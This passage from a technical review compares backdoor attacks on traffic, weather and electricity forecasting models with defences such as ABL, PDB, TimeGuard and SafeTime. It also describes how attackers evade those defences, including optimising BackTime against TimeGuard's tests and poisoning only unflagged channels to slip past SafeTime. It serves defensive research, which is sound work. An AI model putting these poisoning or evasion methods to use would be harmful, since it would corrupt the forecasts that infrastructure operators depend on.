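A defence that ruins the model also raises the triggered error, so they combine both errors into one rating. Let $C_0$ and $P_0$ be the clean and triggered errors without a defence, and $C$ and $P$ the same errors with it. The rating is

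$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{P_0}{P}\right) - \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{C_0}{C}\right)\right].$$

If neither error changes, the rating is 0.5. If the triggered error doubles from 15 to 30 while the clean error rises by 10%, from 17 to 18.7, the rating is (1 + 0.5 − 0.09) / 2, or about 0.70. A rating below 0.5 means the defence did more harm to clean forecasts than to the backdoor.

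The triggered error doesn't measure whether the forecast is right, so a model that outputs nonsense when the trigger is present can score better on it than one that predicts the true traffic.

### Results by family

The table gives the ratings on PEMS03, averaged over the three forecasting models.

| Defence | Approach | Needs clean data | Random | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
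| Spectral signatures | Filters outliers | No | 0.502 | 0.475 | 0.539 |
| TED | Filters outliers | Yes | 0.528 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
| TED++ | Filters outliers | Yes | 0.499 | 0.473 | 0.513 |
| ABL | Uses training loss | No | 0.493 | 0.501 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | Uses training loss | Yes | 0.454 | 0.475 | 0.532 |
| IMS | Prunes with synthetic triggers | Yes | 0.466 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains | Yes | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.594 |
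| Fine-pruning | Prunes and retrains | Yes | 0.633 | 0.647 | 0.623 |
| NAD | Retrains with a cleaner copy as a guide | Yes | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.600 |
| PDB | Adds a defensive backdoor | Yes | 0.693 | 0.652 | 0.639 |

The three filters made almost no difference. TED, which tracks how a sample's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and its successor TED++ did no better than spectral signatures. ABL and ESTI try to recognise poisoned samples by how quickly the model learns them. Their ratings average 0.497 over the Random and BackTime attacks.

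Retraining on clean windows helped more. Nguyen and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training windows in clean form, a considerable advantage because sensor records are hard to verify.

PDB had the best ratings of the thirteen adapted defences. The defender adds their own trigger to some training inputs and shifts the matching targets by a fixed amount. When the model is in use, the defender adds the same trigger to every input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. The defender's backdoor is supposed to override the attacker's. But in this test the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger, which Nguyen and colleagues call unrealistic. PDB works much less well without that knowledge.

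The scores behind these averages vary widely by model and dataset. Against the Random attack, fine-tuning scored 0.832 on FEDformer, 0.602 on SimpleTM and only 0.441 on TimesNet, where it raised the clean error by 20% and the triggered error by 5%. On the weather data, the three filters helped somewhat against the Random attack, scoring between 0.618 and 0.644, but spectral signatures scored only 0.488 against BackTime.

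The other three defences check inputs at run time. Nguyen and colleagues measured them by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. TeCo did best, averaging 0.551. On PEMS03, STRIP scored 0.518 against the Random attack and 0.501 against BackTime. IBD-PSC, which rescales some of the model's internal values and flags inputs whose forecasts hardly change, mostly scored below 0.5.

Some of STRIP's scores were far above 0.5 and others far below it. On the weather data, it scored 0.737 for SimpleTM with FreqBack-TSF and 0.171 for TimesNet with the Random attack. A score of 0.171 means triggered inputs usually looked less suspicious than clean ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the test, but would need triggered inputs to find out.

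STRIP is also slow, since it makes 100 blends of every input. On PEMS03, 200 forecasts took 2.5 seconds without STRIP and 278 seconds with it, or about 1.4 seconds each. Nguyen and colleagues consider such delays impractical for real-time forecasting, but the detectors in PEMS03 deliver new values only every five minutes, so STRIP's accuracy is a bigger problem than its speed on this data set.

### Three poisoned channels out of ten

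Nguyen and colleagues attribute the filters' failure to what they call signal dilution. The attacker alters only some channels, while the filter gives one score to the whole window, so the clean channels can hide the poisoned ones.

Suppose a window has ten channels and a detector scores how unusual each one is. The scores of clean channels follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three channels are poisoned, and their scores average 3. If the defender checks each channel separately and accepts false alarms for 1% of clean channels, the detector flags scores above 2.33 and catches about 75% of the poisoned channels.

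If the defender averages the ten scores instead, a poisoned window scores only 0.9 on average, and the detection rate depends on how strongly the channels are correlated. If the channels are independent, the average of ten clean scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, and a limit with 1% false alarms still catches about 70% of poisoned windows. But traffic detectors rise and fall together at rush hour. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.91, and a limit with the same false-alarm rate catches only about 9%.

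Deleting whole windows is also wasteful, because each deletion removes seven clean channels along with three poisoned ones.

On the weather data, Nguyen and colleagues found that poisoned windows were unusually similar to one another in the attacked channels but not in the others. They also tested an attack that poisoned every channel, leaving no clean channels to dilute the signal. That test covered only PDB and TimeGuard, so it doesn't show whether spectral signatures would have worked better without dilution. Spectral signatures also had to use artificial clusters in place of classes, which may be another obstacle.

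### Why the training loss gives no warning

The training loss measures how far the model's answer for a training sample is from the answer in the data. In an image classifier, the loss of poisoned samples often falls unusually fast, because the trigger alone predicts the label. ABL (anti-backdoor learning) therefore trains the model for a while, sets aside the samples with the lowest loss, and later trains the model to get those samples wrong.

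In forecasting, this difference soon disappears. When Nguyen and colleagues trained FEDformer on weather data poisoned with BackTime, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became almost equal within the first few epochs. They suggest two reasons. The targets are continuous, so the model can reach a low loss on both kinds of window without a sudden switch to one label. The windows also overlap, which creates many partly altered samples.

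*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of windows that overlap an altered stretch of data as $L + H + k - 1$, where $L$ is the number of input steps, $H$ the number of forecast steps and $k$ the length of the stretch. With 12 input steps, 12 forecast steps, and a trigger and pattern that together take ten steps, that is 12 + 12 + 10 − 1, or 33 windows. Only one of them has the whole trigger at the end of the input and the pattern at the start of the target. In others, the trigger falls in the part that the model has to predict, and these windows are hard to learn because the earlier readings contain no sign of it.

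A typical attack also starts an altered stretch at 3% of the time steps. The average window in an attacked channel therefore overlaps one altered stretch, so a defender looking for a small poisoned minority with unusual losses won't find one.

### Classifying sensor records

ABL works much better when the model classifies each sensor record. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested it on spoken Arabic digits, heartbeats and hand gestures in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*. They also extended it into E2ABL, a new method for both images and time series.

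E2ABL adds a second output to the early layers of the network. These layers can learn a simple link between a trigger and a label but are too shallow to learn the real task well. After a short warm-up, the method treats the 20% of samples whose loss fell fastest as suspect and trains the second output on them. The main output learns from the remaining 80%. The 1% of samples with the fastest drop are the most likely to be poisoned, so the method relabels them based on the main output's predictions and adds them to the main output's training data. The defender discards the second output at the end.

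In each test, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training samples. The table gives the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy, both as percentages averaged over three attacks.

| Data | No defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 92.4 / 75.0 | 42.4 / 61.8 | 30.7 / 69.6 | 9.4 / 81.5 | 6.5 / 82.9 |
| Heartbeats | 91.0 / 90.9 | 36.0 / 63.5 | 23.8 / 72.5 | 4.2 / 92.4 | 3.1 / 95.7 |
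| Gestures | 92.6 / 83.0 | 32.5 / 72.6 | 21.8 / 75.9 | 6.3 / 86.7 | 5.7 / 90.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from ABL, the original image method. It cut the average attack success rate to between 4% and 9%. E2ABL lowered the rate by another 0.7 to 3 percentage points and gave higher clean accuracy. Sensor data alone therefore can't explain why ABL fails in forecasting. Like image classifiers, these classifiers have labels and separate samples. The two studies also used different attacks, networks and poisoning rates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

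The hardest attack for E2ABL to stop generates a separate trigger for each record and limits it to 10% of the signal's range. It still succeeded 17% of the time on the digits, 9% on the heartbeats and 15% on the gestures. Jiang, Ma and colleagues introduced this attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022). They observed that time-series models don't easily learn simple triggers because the ordinary signal tends to mask them. If a model learns a trigger slowly, the loss on poisoned samples will stand out less, which might explain why this attack was harder to stop.

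### TimeGuard

Nguyen and colleagues developed TimeGuard after their evaluation. It classifies each channel separately in each window as trusted or suspect. The model still receives all the channels as input, but the training loss includes only the forecasts for trusted ones. If three of a window's ten channels are suspect, the other seven can still be used for training. The defender needs the training record and control of the training, but no clean data.

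The method works as follows:

1. **Backward prediction.** The defender trains a second model for ten epochs to predict the past from the future. The attacker has taught the record to link a trigger to the pattern after it, but not necessarily the pattern to what came before. Poisoned windows should therefore be harder to predict backwards. In each channel, TimeGuard selects the 20% of windows with the lowest backward error.
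2. **Neighbour distance.** The attacker uses similar triggers and patterns many times, so poisoned windows should have unusually close neighbours. TimeGuard selects the 20% of windows in each channel that are furthest from theirs.
3. **First training stage.** The forecasting model trains for ten epochs on the windows that passed both tests.
4. **Expansion.** Over the next 90 epochs, the trusted share of each channel grows from 20% to 50%. At every update, TimeGuard first picks the windows furthest from their neighbours in the untrusted data, 1.25 or 1.5 times as many as it needs. From these it admits the ones with the lowest training loss.

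The neighbour distance of window $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in N_K(i)} (1 - r_{ij}),$$

where $N_K(i)$ is the set of its $K$ nearest neighbours and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between windows $i$ and $j$. The correlation gives most weight to the moments around the boundary between input and forecast, where the trigger meets the pattern. If a window's nearest neighbours all have a correlation of 0.98 with it, its distance is 0.02. At a correlation of 0.85, the distance is 0.15, and TimeGuard is more likely to trust the window.

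An attacker could try to avoid this test by making the poisoned windows less alike. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this weakens the backdoor, because the model learns it from examples that resemble the triggered input. For a simplified model, they prove an upper limit on how far a triggered forecast can be from the attacker's target, and the limit rises as the poisoned inputs spread out. A higher limit doesn't prove that a spread-out attack must fail, so their experiment is more informative. They optimised BackTime to avoid both the neighbour test and the backward test. The modified attack was slightly weaker against an undefended model. It reduced TimeGuard's rating from 0.808 to 0.744, which is still higher than the rating of any older defence against the ordinary attack.

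On PEMS03, TimeGuard's ratings against the three attacks were 0.868, 0.847 and 0.808, averaging 0.841. When Nguyen and colleagues changed it back to trusting or rejecting whole windows, the average over the Random and BackTime attacks fell to 0.493, no better than using no defence. This drop is the strongest evidence for their explanation of why the filters fail.

In the same experiment, the first two steps seemed to matter much less. Removing both tests lowered the ratings by only 0.016 against Random and 0.009 against BackTime, to 0.852 and 0.799. Using the training loss alone in the expansion step lowered them to 0.607 and 0.586. Most of the protection therefore comes from deciding channel by channel and from using neighbour distance while the trusted share grows.

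TimeGuard was less effective on the transformer data, where its rating against BackTime was 0.652, compared with 0.648 for PDB, and the clean error rose by 14%. Training with TimeGuard on PEMS03 took about 1.6 times as long as training without a defence.

Its highest ratings may also overstate how good the repaired forecasts are. With TimeGuard, the triggered error on PEMS03 was 39 against BackTime and 105 against Random, although both attacks use the same shape of target pattern. The random trigger doesn't look like real traffic, and the model may respond with a forecast that is far from both the attacker's pattern and the true values.

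### SafeTime

Obioma and colleagues' defence, SafeTime, looks for the pattern that the attacker wants the model to predict, rather than for the trigger. An attacker can disguise or vary the trigger, but the training data has to contain that pattern for the model to learn it.

They prove this for a forecasting model that minimises squared error. Let $x$ be an input with a trigger, $Y_0$ the values that would naturally have followed it, and $\Delta$ the attacker's change to those values. The best possible forecast $f^*$ satisfies

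$$f^*(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid x].$$

The backdoor therefore changes the forecast by the average amount the attacker changed the values after such inputs. If the attacker adds 20, 30 and 40 vehicles after three similar triggers, the model learns to add 30. Random variation between the copies averages out, but removing what they have in common removes the backdoor. Most models in the experiments minimise a slightly different error, for which the equation isn't exact, but the altered targets must still shift the forecast in the attacker's direction.

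Natural patterns repeat too. In the electricity data, the same stretch of two consecutive days had a correlation of up to 0.978. SafeTime therefore compares each suspicious moment with the same time on other days. Let $A_c(B)$ be the average similarity between a common shape and what channel $c$ does at the suspicious moments $B$. The test statistic is

$$\Gamma_c = A_c(B) - \mathbb{E}\big[A_c(B \text{ shifted by whole days})\big].$$

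If the similarity is 0.9 at the suspicious moments and 0.3 at the same times on other days, the difference is 0.6. For a normal rush hour, the similarity is high in both cases, so the difference is close to 0.

The method has six stages. It finds moments with unusual movements for their time of day, then tests whether those movements share a shape, both within a channel and across channels. Next, it works out which channels carry the shape, excluding each channel's own data from the evidence used to judge it. It then predicts each suspect channel from channels that aren't suspect and checks whether the shape remains in the prediction errors. In the fifth stage, it replaces all the training targets of the flagged channels with estimates from the unflagged ones. The inputs stay the same, so ordinary values now follow any trigger in them. Finally, the defender trains any forecasting model on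 the corrected data.

The replacement works only if the channels carry much of the same information and the attacker left most of them alone. In the traffic and electricity data, the other channels explained a median of 93% to 98% of a channel's variation.

Obioma and colleagues tested SafeTime on five data sets and six forecasting models. They count an attack as successful if the forecast is closer to the attacker's pattern than to the true values. This can happen by chance, so they also subtract the same model's success rate without the trigger to isolate the trigger's effect. The table compares how well SafeTime and TimeGuard defend against BackTime and against TDBA, an attack whose pattern can start some time after the trigger. The last row shows models trained on the unaltered record.

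| Model | BackTime: success | BackTime: trigger's effect | BackTime: change in clean error | TDBA: success | TDBA: trigger's effect | TDBA: change in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.5% | 64.4 points | – | 54.0% | 18.5 points | – |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | 18.1 points | +3.9% | 55.1% | 21.1 points | +6.2% |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | 1.3 points | −8.0% | 32.0% | 3.0 points | −3.9% |
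| Trained on clean data | 23.0% | 11.5 points | −10.7% | 48.9% | 20.7 points | −6.0% |

SafeTime found 2,759 of the 2,765 attacked channels and wrongly flagged 124 others. It did better than TimeGuard on every measure in the table, but the last row shows that even models that had never seen poisoned data responded to the triggers, because a trigger changes the readings from which the model makes its forecast. With TDBA, the triggers affected clean models more than poisoned ones, so TimeGuard's result there doesn't show that it left a backdoor in place. Models trained with SafeTime responded less than clean models, presumably because SafeTime's corrected data include triggers followed by ordinary traffic, so the model learns to ignore the triggers.

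SafeTime's developers tested TimeGuard using its official code and published settings. Its clearest failure was on the weather data, where BackTime still succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 88% without a defence. The average errors in that test correspond to a rating of about 0.69 on the scale that Nguyen and colleagues use. A backdoor can therefore still work most of the time when the rating is well above 0.5, so the ratings of 0.6 to 0.7 that fine-tuning and PDB achieved should be treated with caution. Nguyen and colleagues had reported a rating of 0.874 for TimeGuard against BackTime on weather data, with a partly different set of models.

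They also gave an attacker full knowledge of SafeTime, including its settings and the exact training record. The attacker could run SafeTime on each candidate attack, see which channels it flagged, and change the targets in those channels over six rounds. SafeTime still flagged 351 of 352 attacked channels. In the main versions of this test, it reduced the trigger's effect from 61 to 95 points to at most 1.5 points.

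SafeTime did little against an attacker who gave up the 95 flagged channels in the electricity data and kept only the remaining one. The trigger's effect was 54 to 57 points without a defence and 50 to 56 points with SafeTime. SafeTime also failed to stop a weak attack on a single traffic channel, which had a success rate of 23% with or without it. TimeGuard reduced that rate to 16%. An attacker who needs to falsify only one sensor therefore has a better chance against SafeTime than one who needs to falsify many.

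False alarms are harmful when there are few channels. On the unaltered weather record, SafeTime flagged 8 of the 21 channels. Replacing their targets raised the error on clean data by 4.4% on average, and by 37% for one of the six models. Under another attack on the weather data, SafeTime wrongly flagged 9 channels and the error on clean data tripled.

SafeTime runs once per record, taking 1 to 13 minutes on a single processor core for these data sets, and the defender can then train any number of models on the result. TimeGuard adds 5 to 15 minutes on a graphics card for each model. Both need the training record, so neither helps someone who has bought a trained forecasting model. Nguyen and colleagues mention a competition on spacecraft data in which participants reconstruct triggers from trained forecasting models, but the participants also get clean data and clean models of the same design.
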